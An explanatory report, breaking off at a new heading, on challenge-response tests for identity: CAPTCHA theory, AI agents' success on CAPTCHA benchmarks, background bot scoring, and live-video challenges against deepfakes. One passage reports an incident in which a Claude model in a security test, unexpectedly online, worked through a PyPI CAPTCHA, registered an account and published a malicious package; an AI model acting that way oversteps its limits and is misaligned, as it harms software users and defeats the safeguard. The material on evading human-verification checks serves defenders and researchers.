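# Challenge-response tests for telling genuine from impersonated identity as AI improves

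## How a challenge can test an identity claim

In a challenge-response test, a verifier sets a fresh task and judges a claimant's claim by the answer. A claimant whose claim is false is an impostor. Bank cards, car keys and website sign-up forms all use such tests. Some tests rely on a secret that the genuine claimant holds, and others on an ability that impostors supposedly lack, such as reading distorted letters. Better AI models most directly threaten the tests that rely on an ability.

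### Five claims

An identity claim need not involve a name. A company that gives away email accounts may only want to know that the visitor is human. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) made the case for such a check at a time when programs were signing up for thousands of free accounts a minute.

An employee who takes a video call from the chief executive about an urgent payment needs to know that the caller really is the chief executive. A deepfake (AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that imitates a real person) can make an impostor's claim look true. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reported charges in the United States against three people accused of using deepfakes to pose as executives and lawyers. The charges are so far unproven.

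An online poll needs evidence that each account belongs to a real person who holds only one such account. This evidence is usually called proof of personhood. In 1999 the website Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and it logged network addresses to stop repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted repeatedly anyway. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that a poll must admit only humans. That would have stopped the programs, but not a student voting by hand from several addresses. Proof of personhood does not require a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, distinguish between knowing that "a" person is behind an account and knowing "who" it is.

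Some sites now want the opposite of the email company's check, which is to confirm that a user is an AI agent. An agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as operating a browser, to reach a goal. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the impostor is a person who posts while posing as an agent. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats confirming that a user is an agent as a separate problem, which neither a test for humans nor a login can solve.

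A service can also make a claim about itself, as when a reseller says it provides access to a particular AI model. A developer who pays for that access sees only the text that comes back, so the reseller could be running a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official and resold access to one Google model and found that accuracy on a medical benchmark was about 84% through official access and about 37% through the resellers examined.

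A test can settle one of these claims without settling related ones. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes that sites admit only visitors vouched for by a person with a state identity document. The site can then confirm that such a person exists, but not who that person is or whether they are reading the page themselves, since the design lets people send a program in their place.

### One exchange, from challenge to decision

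In Animal-PIX, a 2003 design, the verifier picks a random picture of a common animal, distorts it randomly, sends it to the claimant with a list of twenty animals, and starts a timer. The claimant sends back one name from the list. The verifier accepts the claim if the name is right and time has not run out, and otherwise rejects it.

The random choice is meant to stop impostors from reusing recorded answers. An impostor who recorded yesterday's exchange has only the answer to yesterday's picture. If there are twenty equally common animals, that answer will be right today about one time in twenty, which is no better than a blind guess. Cryptographic systems reduce that chance almost to zero by using a long random number as the challenge. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its 2025 guidelines on authentication that a verifier can easily spot a replayed message because the message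 lacks the current number. A password, by contrast, is the same every time, so a thief who records it once can use it again.

The time limit excludes claimants who could find the answer only by a slower method, and some designs test speed itself.

A verifier can wrongly accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or wrongly turn away a genuine claimant (a false rejection). Making the test stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The added false rejections affect some people more than others. Von Ahn and colleagues note that colour-blind people may do badly on any test that depends on telling colours apart, and that a claimant's first language can matter too. A test with a low average rate of false rejection may therefore be close to unusable for some people.

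### Secrets and abilities

A verifier can trust a correct answer for two different reasons. One is that producing the answer required a secret. Typically the claimant holds a private key, a long number stored on a device, and uses it to compute a digital signature on the verifier's random challenge. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but there is no known practical way to produce it without the private key. Even a very capable AI model does not help, because forging a signature requires a computation such as factoring a very large number. Adler and colleagues point out that neither people nor AI systems have an efficient method for this. If attackers get better at it, the defender can switch to longer keys.

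The verifier learns from a valid signature that the claimant has the key. Xu and colleagues observe that a person, a simple script and an AI agent can all hold the same valid credential, and the check gives the same result for each. Someone must also issue the keys in advance and link each one to the right owner. A mistake at that stage affects every later login.

The other reason to trust an answer is that impostors lack the ability to produce it. A test of this kind requires no earlier contact, so a website can give a stranger a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. However, the verifier then depends on the current state of technology, which changes without notice.

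A test of ability and a test of possession can also work in sequence. Adler and colleagues propose credentials that an issuer grants only after a partly offline check, such as one that requires appearing in person or showing a physical document. The holder then proves possession cryptographically. The design assumes that AI systems can neither pass as people in the physical world nor break modern cryptography. The applicant takes the test of ability at enrolment, and perhaps again at renewal, instead of on every visit.

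### The 2003 definition of CAPTCHA

The idea of testing for a human over the web is older than the word CAPTCHA. Naor's 1990s manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, suggested challenges that are easy for people but that the best known programs often fail. Von Ahn and colleagues later added a formal definition, modelled on the way cryptographers state their assumptions.

They begin with the notion of an AI problem, which consists of a set of questions, a rule for drawing questions at random and a function that gives the right answers. Such a problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ, and if AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA under two conditions:

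- At least a fraction α of all people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Any program that passes with probability greater than η can serve as a component in a (δ, τ) solution to some hard AI problem.

Only experiments with people can establish the first condition. The second requires a reduction, which is a mathematical proof that passing the test would mean solving the problem.

The definition also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers behind each challenge. This rules out some tests that would work in practice. For example, a verifier might ask whether a paragraph comes from a secret book or from a text generator. Programs might well fail, but anyone who had the book could pass without any advance in AI, so the test is not a CAPTCHA.

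The paper's best-known argument follows from the second condition. Either nobody writes a program that passes, and websites can use the test to tell people from machines, or somebody does, and a hard AI problem has been solved. The authors call this a win-win situation and recommend choosing problems whose solutions would be useful. By comparison, they say, a fast method of factoring large numbers would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

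The argument is sound as far as the reduction goes, but the test then in use at Yahoo had no reduction. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed it about 80% of the time, but there was no proof that a program able to pass it could read text distorted in other ways. Von Ahn and colleagues still welcomed the result as progress. The two wins also go to different parties, because researchers gain from a broken test while the website that relied on it has to find another.

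"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" acknowledges that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that people pass, since the human brain is itself a program that passes it. The paper also notes that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. It argues that a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time allowed for an answer. A program written next year cannot undo a decision made today, whereas it could expose an encrypted message that has to stay private for decades. That defence is fair so long as there is always another hard problem to move to.

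### What repetition can and cannot do

Cryptographers respond to faster attackers by lengthening the key. Challenges based on AI problems have no equivalent setting, so von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating the challenge. If the best program passes one round with probability 0.10, it passes two independent rounds with probability 0.01.

Repeating a challenge separates people from machines less well once machines are good at it. Suppose that people pass each round 98% of the time and machines 90%, and that the rounds are independent. A verifier that requires ten correct answers out of ten admits about 35% of machines (0.90¹⁰) and 82% of people (0.98¹⁰), so it wrongly rejects almost one person in five.

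Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets address this difficulty in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (2007), which takes CAPTCHA as an example, by setting many challenges and accepting anyone who scores above a threshold between the two success rates. They proved that this widens the gap even when the verifier sends all the challenges at once. With the same success rates of 98% and 90%, the rules compare as follows.

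| Rule for acceptance | People admitted | Machines admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One round, correct | 98% | 90% |
| Ten rounds, all correct | 82% | 35% |
| Ten rounds, at least nine correct | 98% | 74% |
| One hundred rounds, at least 95 correct | 98% | 6% |

The last rule separates the two groups well, but few people would answer a hundred puzzles to open an email account. The test also needs more rounds as machines improve and the gap narrows. In the general bound from the 2003 paper, the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of two percentage points requires sixteen times as many rounds as a gap of eight.

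If machines also reach 98%, adding rounds cannot separate them from people, because a machine will reach any required score as often as a person does. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, found no significant difference between the scores of people and AI agents on 13 of 30 short tasks. On other tasks a gap remains, and it can favour either people or machines. In *GestaltBench* (2026), people recognised the target in one family of images about 83% of the time, against 8% for the best model, while in another family the best model led by 88% to 71%.

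Assuming that rounds are independent is also optimistic. A colour-blind person who fails one colour puzzle will probably fail the next, so extra rounds of the same kind won't correct the error.

### Relay

Even with a wide gap and an unbroken key, the verifier can be wrong about where an answer came from. The mathematician John Conway described this difficulty as a chess problem in 1976. In the version in *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014), a little girl plays two grandmasters, Fischer and Spassky, by post, with White against one and Black against the other. She forwards each of Fischer's moves to Spassky and each of Spassky's replies to Fischer, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. She will win one of the games or draw both, without needing to know the rules.

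An impostor can relay a challenge by passing it to someone or something else that can answer it, then returning that answer as their own. Using a new challenge each time does not prevent this, because the relayed answer is also new. The impostor does not need to understand or decrypt anything. Researchers have shown that keyless entry systems in cars are vulnerable to relay, because a correct reply shows that the right key took part but not that the key is beside the door.

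Tests based on a secret can be partly protected against an impostor who relays someone else's answer. NIST warns that when people type a one-time code into a fake website, its operator can pass the code to the real one and get in. The real site accepts the code because it is correct and current, and nothing ties it to a particular connection. The claimant's device can prevent this by signing an identifier of the connection together with the rest of its answer, so that an answer made for the fake site's connection fails on any other.

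Ability-based tests have nothing comparable, because a stranger who solves a puzzle has no key to sign with. According to Porcelli, by 2010 a market was already reselling human labour to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports similar prices today, with human workers used when automated recognition fails. When a worker solves the puzzle, the answer comes from a human but the visitor is still a program. The win-win argument does not cover this case, because the test fails without any AI problem being solved. A timer helps little when an honest visitor needs several seconds to answer and forwarding the puzzle adds only a fraction of a second.

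Signing the connection does not help either when a key's owner is willing to lend it. The holder of a genuine credential can answer challenges on a program's behalf, or rent the credential out, and the signature will be valid each time. Porcelli accepts that people will delegate in this way and tries instead to limit how many separate visitors one person can appear to be on a site within a set period.

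## CAPTCHA puzzles and the background scoring that replaced many of them

Websites have changed their CAPTCHAs several times as programs learned to pass the old ones. Distorted text gave way to grids of photographs, and later to puzzles in which the visitor drags, rotates or clicks things in order. Many sites now show most visitors no puzzle and instead calculate a score from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. AI agents can pass many of the puzzles that remain, and commercial services sell solutions for about a cent or less each.

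### From distorted text to interactive puzzles

Early CAPTCHAs showed letters that overlapped or had specks and lines across them, so programs had trouble telling where one letter ended and the next began. Mori and Malik's program had beaten Yahoo's version by 2003, and neural networks later beat many other designs. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) cites solvers with success rates above 94%. Sites also offered spoken versions for people who could not see the letters, until ordinary speech recognition software could transcribe them.

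In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, visitors mark the squares of a grid that contain, for example, traffic lights. Recognising objects in photographs was once much harder for programs than reading, but deep learning removed most of that extra difficulty. One solver reached 70% accuracy by exploiting repeated images. Choosing challenges at random gives less protection when the pool is small, because attackers may have seen them before.

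爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) reports that a doctoral student at ETH Zurich built a model in 2024 to test Google's "I'm not a robot" check and found it easy to defeat. The article also cites a 2023 comparison by Searles and colleagues. For the puzzle types with data on both people and programs, people in the 2023 study answered correctly 50% to 85% of the time, while programs in earlier research had scored 85% to 100%. A puzzle on which programs outscore people does not meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA.

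Next came interactive puzzles, in which the visitor slides a piece into a gap, restores a scrambled picture or clicks small icons in a given order. A program that only recognises objects cannot solve these, because they also require understanding the instruction and operating the page. Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can do both. Ousat and colleagues cite a system by Deng and colleagues that solved 63.5% of reasoning puzzles on average and could adapt to unfamiliar designs.

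That adaptability matters more than the percentage, because a general-purpose model can attempt a new type of puzzle on the day it appears. Attackers used to need new training data whenever a site changed its puzzles, so a site could gain some time by retiring a broken type.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

Most tests of web-browsing agents leave out pages with CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made up entirely of CAPTCHAs, with 225 puzzles of 20 types. An agent received a screenshot of a real browser, chose a click, drag or keystroke, and repeated this with a new screenshot until it submitted an answer. The researchers left out distorted text and plain image classification because simple recognition programs could already solve them. They could not copy commercial puzzles, so they used images drawn by designers or generated by GPT-4o.

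People passed 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0%, and agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25.0%. Each agent was given one puzzle of each type, and almost all the scores are multiples of five, which suggests that a run contained twenty puzzles. If so, the o3 agent solved eight, and one lucky answer would have raised any agent's score by five points. The gap between agents and people is much too wide to be explained by luck, but luck may have affected the order of the weaker agents.

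The puzzles were short, taking people an average of 2.94 steps by Luo and colleagues' count. Clicking on a fox, for instance, takes two steps, finding the fox and clicking on it. For a puzzle about clicking icons in order, a human annotator counted three steps and o3 counted five, because o3 listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. The researchers see this as a sign that models overthink simple tasks. It is weak evidence about why the agents failed, since a model may not carry out a task the way it describes it.

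*COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 of the same puzzle types, counting GPT-5.1 twice, with and without extended reasoning. The models worked without a browser, seeing only the picture and the instruction and answering in text. On average, they were right on the first attempt 42.3% of the time. GPT-5 did best, at 59.4%.

Average scores were above 40% on eleven puzzle types, including picking out an animal and following a path. Scores stayed below 20% on six others, and rewriting the instructions for the models barely helped.

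Wang and colleagues also estimated how often models would pass if a site let visitors try again after a mistake. If attempts are independent, a model that passes with probability p will pass at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. A success rate of 60% becomes 94%, 40% becomes 78%, and 20% becomes 49%. Retries make a test much easier to pass, but sites allow them because people make mistakes too. The researchers calculated most of these figures from first-attempt scores and checked the method on some of the puzzle types.

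Both benchmarks count a rare puzzle as much as a common one. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each category of puzzle by how often a web visitor would meet it. The researchers sorted the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 18 categories, then set the weights by simulating a visitor following links at random. On this measure, a small model they had trained on synthetic puzzles had a pass rate 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they compared. Scores for general-purpose models can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with a model trained for the job.

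### When the solving process counts

The most detailed of these benchmarks is *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), which Song, Su and colleagues published in June 2026. They tested eight models on ten families of puzzles, varying the difficulty and adding distracting material to the surrounding page. In some runs, they also checked how the agent had reached its answer. The five leading models had these average success rates:

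| Model | Clean pages (ten families) | Distracting pages (ten families) | Hard variants (five families) | Answer only (eight families) | Answer and process (eight families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
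| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

The other three models averaged about 20% or less even on clean pages.

Four of the five leading models read distorted text correctly every time, and Grok 4 did so almost every time. The oldest kind of CAPTCHA therefore offers no protection against them.

The hard variants had less tolerance for misplaced pieces and more similar-looking options. They cover only five families, and on those five Claude Opus 4.6 fell from an average of about 98% on the ordinary versions to 62% on the hard ones, a steeper fall than the table suggests. A site could use the harder versions, but people would presumably make more mistakes on them too. 爱范儿 compares a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof rubbish bin, which has to keep out the cleverest bear and still open for the least able person.

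For the process check, the benchmark recorded the agent's actions and applied rules specific to each puzzle family. The rules covered whether the agent had really interacted with the page, whether its clicks and drags looked plausible, and whether each change to the puzzle was a legal move. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. On scrambled-tile puzzles, it fell from 96.5% to zero. The model had found the right arrangement almost every time, so its actions, rather than its understanding of the picture, probably caused most of those failures.

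Some of the difference between scores with and without the process check is noise. Qwen-Max scored 2.5% with the check and 0.7% without it, although an extra condition cannot make a test easier. GPT-5.4 also did better on the tiles with the check than without it. The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 is far larger than either of these changes.

It is less clear how well such a check would work on a real website. The rules ran in a simulator and do not reproduce a commercial detection system. The main results cover only models, so they do not show how many people the same rules would reject. Someone who uses a switch, a keyboard or eye tracking instead of a mouse might produce an unusual record of actions while solving the puzzle honestly. Agents may also improve quickly if developers train them to click and drag, since those skills are useful for much ordinary office work.

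### Which puzzles stay hard

Wang and colleagues name five types that stayed hard for every model they tried:

- clicking items in a given order
- placing a dot at a described position
- marking out an area
- adding up dice
- selecting the right patches of an image

A sixth type of puzzle, matching a rotation, had seemed equally hard, but GPT-5 solved half of these puzzles after seeing some solved examples. The researchers expect AI to defeat this type completely.

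The main difficulty in several of these puzzles is positioning. A model can pick an animal from a row of choices with only a rough idea of where things are, but it needs exact coordinates to place a dot correctly. GPT-5 often described the right spot in words and then gave a point slightly outside the permitted area. People rarely notice positioning as a separate step, because they can see the pointer and adjust it as they move.

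Other errors came after the model had read each die or icon correctly. In its written reasoning, it sometimes added the numbers wrongly or put an object in the wrong place in the sequence. At other times, the reasoning was right but the final answer did not match it.

The later HLL results suggest that some of this is changing. Claude Opus 4.6 aligned sliders and jigsaw pieces correctly about 98% of the time on clean pages, so precise placement is no longer a reliable obstacle for the best models. Clicking small icons in order was harder, with a best score of 55.5%. Yet the same model reached 96.5% when it had to click natural images in order, so keeping track of a sequence cannot be the whole problem. Any comparison between the two benchmarks is rough because they used different puzzles and gave the models different ways to answer.

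Optical illusions are another candidate. According to Wang and colleagues, Ding and colleagues designed illusion-based puzzles in 2025 on which leading models did little better than random guessing. But the results of GestaltBench were mixed, so a designer cannot assume that people will do better than models on an image that exploits human perception.

Any list of hard puzzle types also goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues themselves advise site operators to retest their puzzles regularly against new models and replace those that weaken. For each replacement, the operator has to find a new type that people can still solve.

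### Two reports from September 2026

GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a web game by the developer Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs, according to an OpenAI engineer's announcement reported by Lausson (2026) in *« I'm Not a Robot »*. The levels become increasingly absurd, and players have to find Wally in a crowded drawing, draw a perfect circle, park a car and break up with a virtual girlfriend.

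The second comes from an Anthropic report on four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In one, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model decided to register an account on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and ran into a CAPTCHA.

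According to press coverage of the transcript, the model had to pick out the shape that did not match the others and kept returning to the same images without settling on an answer. It took so long that the challenge expired, and at one point it failed to detect that the puzzle had opened in a new window, according to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026). Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* that hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages deal with the CAPTCHA.

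Capelouto (2026) wrote in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the test had stumped Claude Mythos 5. It delayed the model's unauthorised access but did not prevent it. According to Anthropic's summary, the model eventually registered an account and used it to publish a malicious package.

The two reports are compatible, since they concern different models in different settings and neither gives a success rate. Schneier, a security expert, compared them and found it hard to know what to believe. Readers who commented on Schneier's post had worked out some of the game's rules by trial and error, which the game allows. A live CAPTCHA can expire, replace its question or fail to load properly, and the agent has to handle these problems as well as the picture. HLL showed the same difference between finding an answer and operating the page, though the models it tested predate GPT-6 Astra.

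For a site operator, the game result is a better guide to what comes next because it shows that a general-purpose model can get through dozens of unrelated interactive puzzles, including some that people find infuriating. An operator who relied on the Anthropic episode instead would be counting on one model's clumsiness with a web page.

### Paid solving and the argument from cost

An impostor without a capable model can relay the puzzle to a commercial solving service, which uses human workers, models or both. Ousat and colleagues list prices from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand puzzles for seven services. They cite an estimate that puts the market at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year. They also cite research that found AI solvers now rival the human workers at major providers.

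At 2025 prices, people could still solve CAPTCHA puzzles for less than a leading general-purpose AI model. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could solve the easy puzzle types for less than ten cents each, while the hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Earlier measurements put the price of human solving services at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. Cheaper or specially trained models would change that comparison even if the best models became no more capable.

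In a February 2026 post, hCaptcha, which provides both visible puzzles and invisible detection, argues that puzzles remain useful even though AI models have become better at solving them (hCaptcha, 2026). It says that puzzles raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down, which reduces their total volume. It adds that most visitors to sites on its paid plans see no puzzle. hCaptcha has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on who offers it.

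The argument is strongest where each attempt is worth very little. In credential stuffing, attackers try stolen usernames and passwords on other sites, hoping that some people have reused them. Ousat and colleagues cite the internet company Akamai's count of 193 billion such attempts in 2024. If every attempt had required solving a puzzle, at a dollar per thousand solutions, the attackers would have paid $193 million. Most attempts fail and earn nothing, so even a tenth of a cent each could make many of them unprofitable.

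The same fee of half a cent will not deter an attacker when a single success is valuable, such as a concert ticket that can be resold for a fifty-dollar profit. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis in which 65% of attacks by 22 credential-stuffing groups involved paid solving services, even though most of the targets had some form of bot detection.

Defending CAPTCHAs because they raise attackers' costs gives up most of the original claim. The 2003 test was supposed to establish that the visitor was human, but a puzzle that anyone can have solved for a fraction of a cent works more like a small toll. 爱范儿 makes a similar point, that a question meant to judge identity has become an expense that an attacker can outsource. Genuine visitors also lose time and fail attempts, especially those with poor eyesight or unsteady hands.

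### Scoring visitors in the background

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing. It monitors the session and gives the site a score from 0.0 to 1.0, with higher scores for visitors who look more trustworthy. The site decides how to use the score. By default it accepts 0.5 or more, and it may ask visitors who score lower for another form of proof, such as a code sent by email.

Some of the signals concern the browser and device, such as whether the browser behaves as if a program is controlling it. Others concern behaviour on the page. According to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, Google says that reCAPTCHA v3 considers mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history. People type at varying speeds and go back to correct mistakes, while simple bots type at an unnaturally steady pace. A scoring system can also consider the visitor's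 reputation, for example whether the same browser or network has caused trouble elsewhere.

Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, relies more on background checks of the browser than on puzzles, whether it shows a checkbox or stays invisible. The older reCAPTCHA v2 also evaluates the visitor in the background, but it shows an image grid when that evaluation is inconclusive or suggests a bot.

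Ousat and colleagues looked for these products on the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites. About one page in ten contained at least one of them. reCAPTCHA v3 made up 67% of the installations found, reCAPTCHA v2 25%, Turnstile 5% and hCaptcha 3%. Sites often place such checks only on pages for signing up or paying, so the true number of sites using them is higher, and the shares may differ on those pages.

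Site owners prefer scoring mainly because puzzles drive away customers. A shopper who fails two image grids may leave, and the shop loses a sale without learning whether it also stopped a bot. Scoring also draws on the whole visit, so it may catch a program that answers a puzzle correctly but moves through the rest of the site oddly.

In background scoring, the verifier examines what visitors bring with them and how they behave. It sets no fresh task, so much of this testing is no longer strictly challenge-response. An attacker therefore has no question to relay and gains nothing from solving puzzles better. However, Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University found that automated visitors could get past both puzzles and background scoring, because an attacker can also provide any sign of trust that ordinary people can easily provide.

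AI agents make behavioural signals less reliable because they use a website much as a person would. A scripted bot fills in a form in a fixed sequence at fixed intervals, while an agent reads the page in an ordinary browser and reacts to it. Even before such agents existed, researchers had trained programs to imitate human mouse movements well enough to get good scores from reCAPTCHA v3.

### Comparing the scoring systems

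Independent comparisons of these products are scarce. Roundtable sells a scoring system called Proof of Human and has compared it with four competitors. In its undated *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, bots carried out five tasks, including signing up for an account and writing a product review. A third of the bots were simple scripts, a third were tools that control a person's real browser, and a third were AI agents. Roundtable tested each detection system on 150 sessions.

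Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile last. In one example, Roundtable's system flagged the ChatGPT agent filling in a sign-up form, but reCAPTCHA v3 did not. The company says the top three systems ranked higher because they analyse behaviour as well as the device, while the other two rely mostly on device and network characteristics.

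That explanation is plausible, but overall averages cannot confirm it. Since each kind of bot made up a third of the sessions, a system could reach 33% by catching every simple script and nothing else, or by catching a third of each kind. The difference matters to a site operator worried mainly about AI agents, because the first system would miss all of them.

A more serious gap is that Roundtable did not measure how often the systems reject people. A system that labelled every visitor a bot would have scored 100%, so the scores do not show whether the leading product is better at telling people from bots or simply stricter. The company acknowledges this, and also that it tested the systems against bots in their default configurations, not against an attacker trying to avoid detection. Other researchers could not repeat the comparison because Roundtable had not released the data.

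The benchmark counted a session as caught if hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refused to try, though Roundtable notes that most could solve the puzzles easily when they tried. hCaptcha's score therefore partly reflects AI companies' policies against their agents solving these puzzles, and an attacker would choose an agent without such a policy.

### Device signals in place of puzzles

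Google has since brought both versions of reCAPTCHA into a broader product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which also covers account protection and fraudulent transactions. According to Ousat and colleagues, the existing checks still work the same way under the new name. Checking whether a visitor is human is now part of a larger assessment of whether the visit is likely to cause harm. This suits a shop, which may be happy for a program to buy a jacket for its owner but wants to stop a person from paying with a stolen card.

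Evidence about a device can indicate that a visit comes from a real browser on a real computer, which is enough to expose many simple scripts. It does not show whether a person is operating the browser, which is what puzzles were meant to test. An AI agent working on its owner's laptop has a genuine device and browser, and perhaps years of genuine browsing history.

Device checks can also block people who would have passed a puzzle. Someone with an old phone, an unusual browser or strict privacy settings may be unable to supply the required signals. Unless the site offers another way in, they may have to buy new equipment or give up some privacy, whereas a visitor who fails a puzzle can try another.

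## Challenges during live video and voice calls

A caller who poses as a company's finance chief is usually a person who talks and moves normally while software replaces their voice or face, so a CAPTCHA does not help. Several research groups have designed challenges that people can do easily but the software cannot reproduce well. In published tests, these challenges exposed most fakes. However, the largest tests used generators that are now several years old, and newer generators can already handle some of the challenges.

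### Why a live fake is harder to make than a recorded one

Someone who forges a recording can use a large, slow model, throw away the bad takes and edit the rest. An impostor can do none of this with a real-time deepfake, which alters a caller's face or voice during the conversation. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) defines a voice fake as real-time only if the listener hears the converted speech within a second of the impostor speaking. The software therefore has to convert a sentence in short pieces, before the impostor has finished saying it.

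Video is more demanding to fake live. In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) treat 15 frames a second as fast enough for a call. The face-swap program they timed managed 1.2 frames a second on an ordinary processor and 23.5 with a graphics card. For every frame, such a program finds the impostor's face, works out its position and expression, generates the target's face to match, and blends it into the picture. An unexpected movement or object can disrupt any of these steps, and the program has no time to repair the result.

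How well face-swap software works also depends on the footage used to train it. Mittal and colleagues trained four face-swap models, each on video of a person turning in one of four directions, and each model worked well only for a limited range of angles. A fifth model, trained on all four directions, handled all of them. A private person with a few photographs online is therefore harder to imitate in an unusual pose than a celebrity.

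Asking a caller to read out a random text is no longer enough. Yasur and colleagues describe an earlier system that did this, assuming that nobody could produce the target's face and voice in time. A human impostor can now read the text aloud while software converts their face and voice into the target's. A useful challenge therefore has to require something the software was not trained to produce. Details such as how far to turn the head also have to be random, as in other challenge-response tests.

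### Covering, pressing and lighting the face

GOTCHA, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024, sorts video challenges into four classes:

- moving the head or body
- covering part of the face with a hand or an object
- deforming the face, by pressing on it or changing expression
- changing the light that falls on it

The researchers filmed 47 people sitting normally and carrying out eight challenges. They then used three programs to make fakes in which each participant impersonated each of the others. Only one of the programs needed training on ordinary footage of each target. The collection has 409 genuine clips and 55,838 fakes.

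Forty-three people who had passed a short test in spotting flaws then judged a sample of 150 clips. The researchers made the task harder by choosing impostors who resembled their targets. The judges' ratings had an AUC of 88.6%, which is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing would give 50%. Applying a fixed cut-off to the ratings classified 81.2% of clips correctly.

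Mittal and colleagues do not give these two figures separately for clips with and without challenges, but they report that challenges raised the suspicion score of the target-trained fakes by 25% and of genuine clips by 12%. Honest callers also look odder with a hand over their face.

For automated judging, the researchers first tried two existing deepfake detectors, which had AUCs of 50.0% and 53.7%. Their own system reached 80.1%. It scores each clip for visible flaws and gives the maximum score of 100% if it cannot detect the requested action. The table shows the average score across the three programs, and how often the system detected the action in fakes from the target-trained program.

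| Challenge | Class | Average score for fakes | Target-trained fakes in which the system found the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.0% | – |
| Turning the head | Movement | 26.5% | 97.6% |
| Flashing a light | Light | 49.1% | 51.6% |
| Changing expression | Deforming | 61.3% | 30.1% |
| Putting on sunglasses | Covering | 67.7% | 51.8% |
| Sticking out the tongue | Deforming | 82.0% | 20.3% |
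| Putting on a face mask | Covering | 82.6% | 22.0% |
| Pressing a finger on the face | Deforming | 82.7% | 20.3% |
| Covering the face with a hand | Covering | 91.4% | 11.2% |

Covering the face degraded the fakes most, followed by deforming it. The paper's text ranks head movement above light, but its machine scores put light higher. Flashing lights also confused the human judges, who misidentified some genuine callers and some fakes.

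The high scores come mostly from missing actions. When an impostor raised a hand, the program often drew the target's face over it. When only visible flaws were counted, the target-trained fakes scored 12.4% with a hand over the face, hardly more than the 10.3% without any challenge. A program that kept the hand in the picture would therefore remove most of this challenge's advantage. The visible-flaw score also requires a genuine recording of the target doing the same thing, which a verifier on a real call would not have.

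The researchers then built a stronger fake, training it for about three weeks on more varied footage and adding a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. It handled several of the challenges much better, especially those that covered the face. When they gave it four challenges in a row, the average suspicion score from both people and software rose close to 90% in under a minute. That experiment involved only ten identities. The reported scores are for fakes alone, so they do not show how honest callers would fare.

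In a survey of 25 participants, people were most willing to turn their heads in an online meeting and least willing to stick out their tongues or flash a light at themselves. The most effective challenges ranked near the middle for willingness. A willing caller may still be unable to perform the action, perhaps because of a stiff neck, a tremor or facial paralysis. Mittal and colleagues note that verifiers can insist more firmly on challenges in job interviews and online exams, but an honest person also loses the most by failing in those calls.

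### Four checks on a voice

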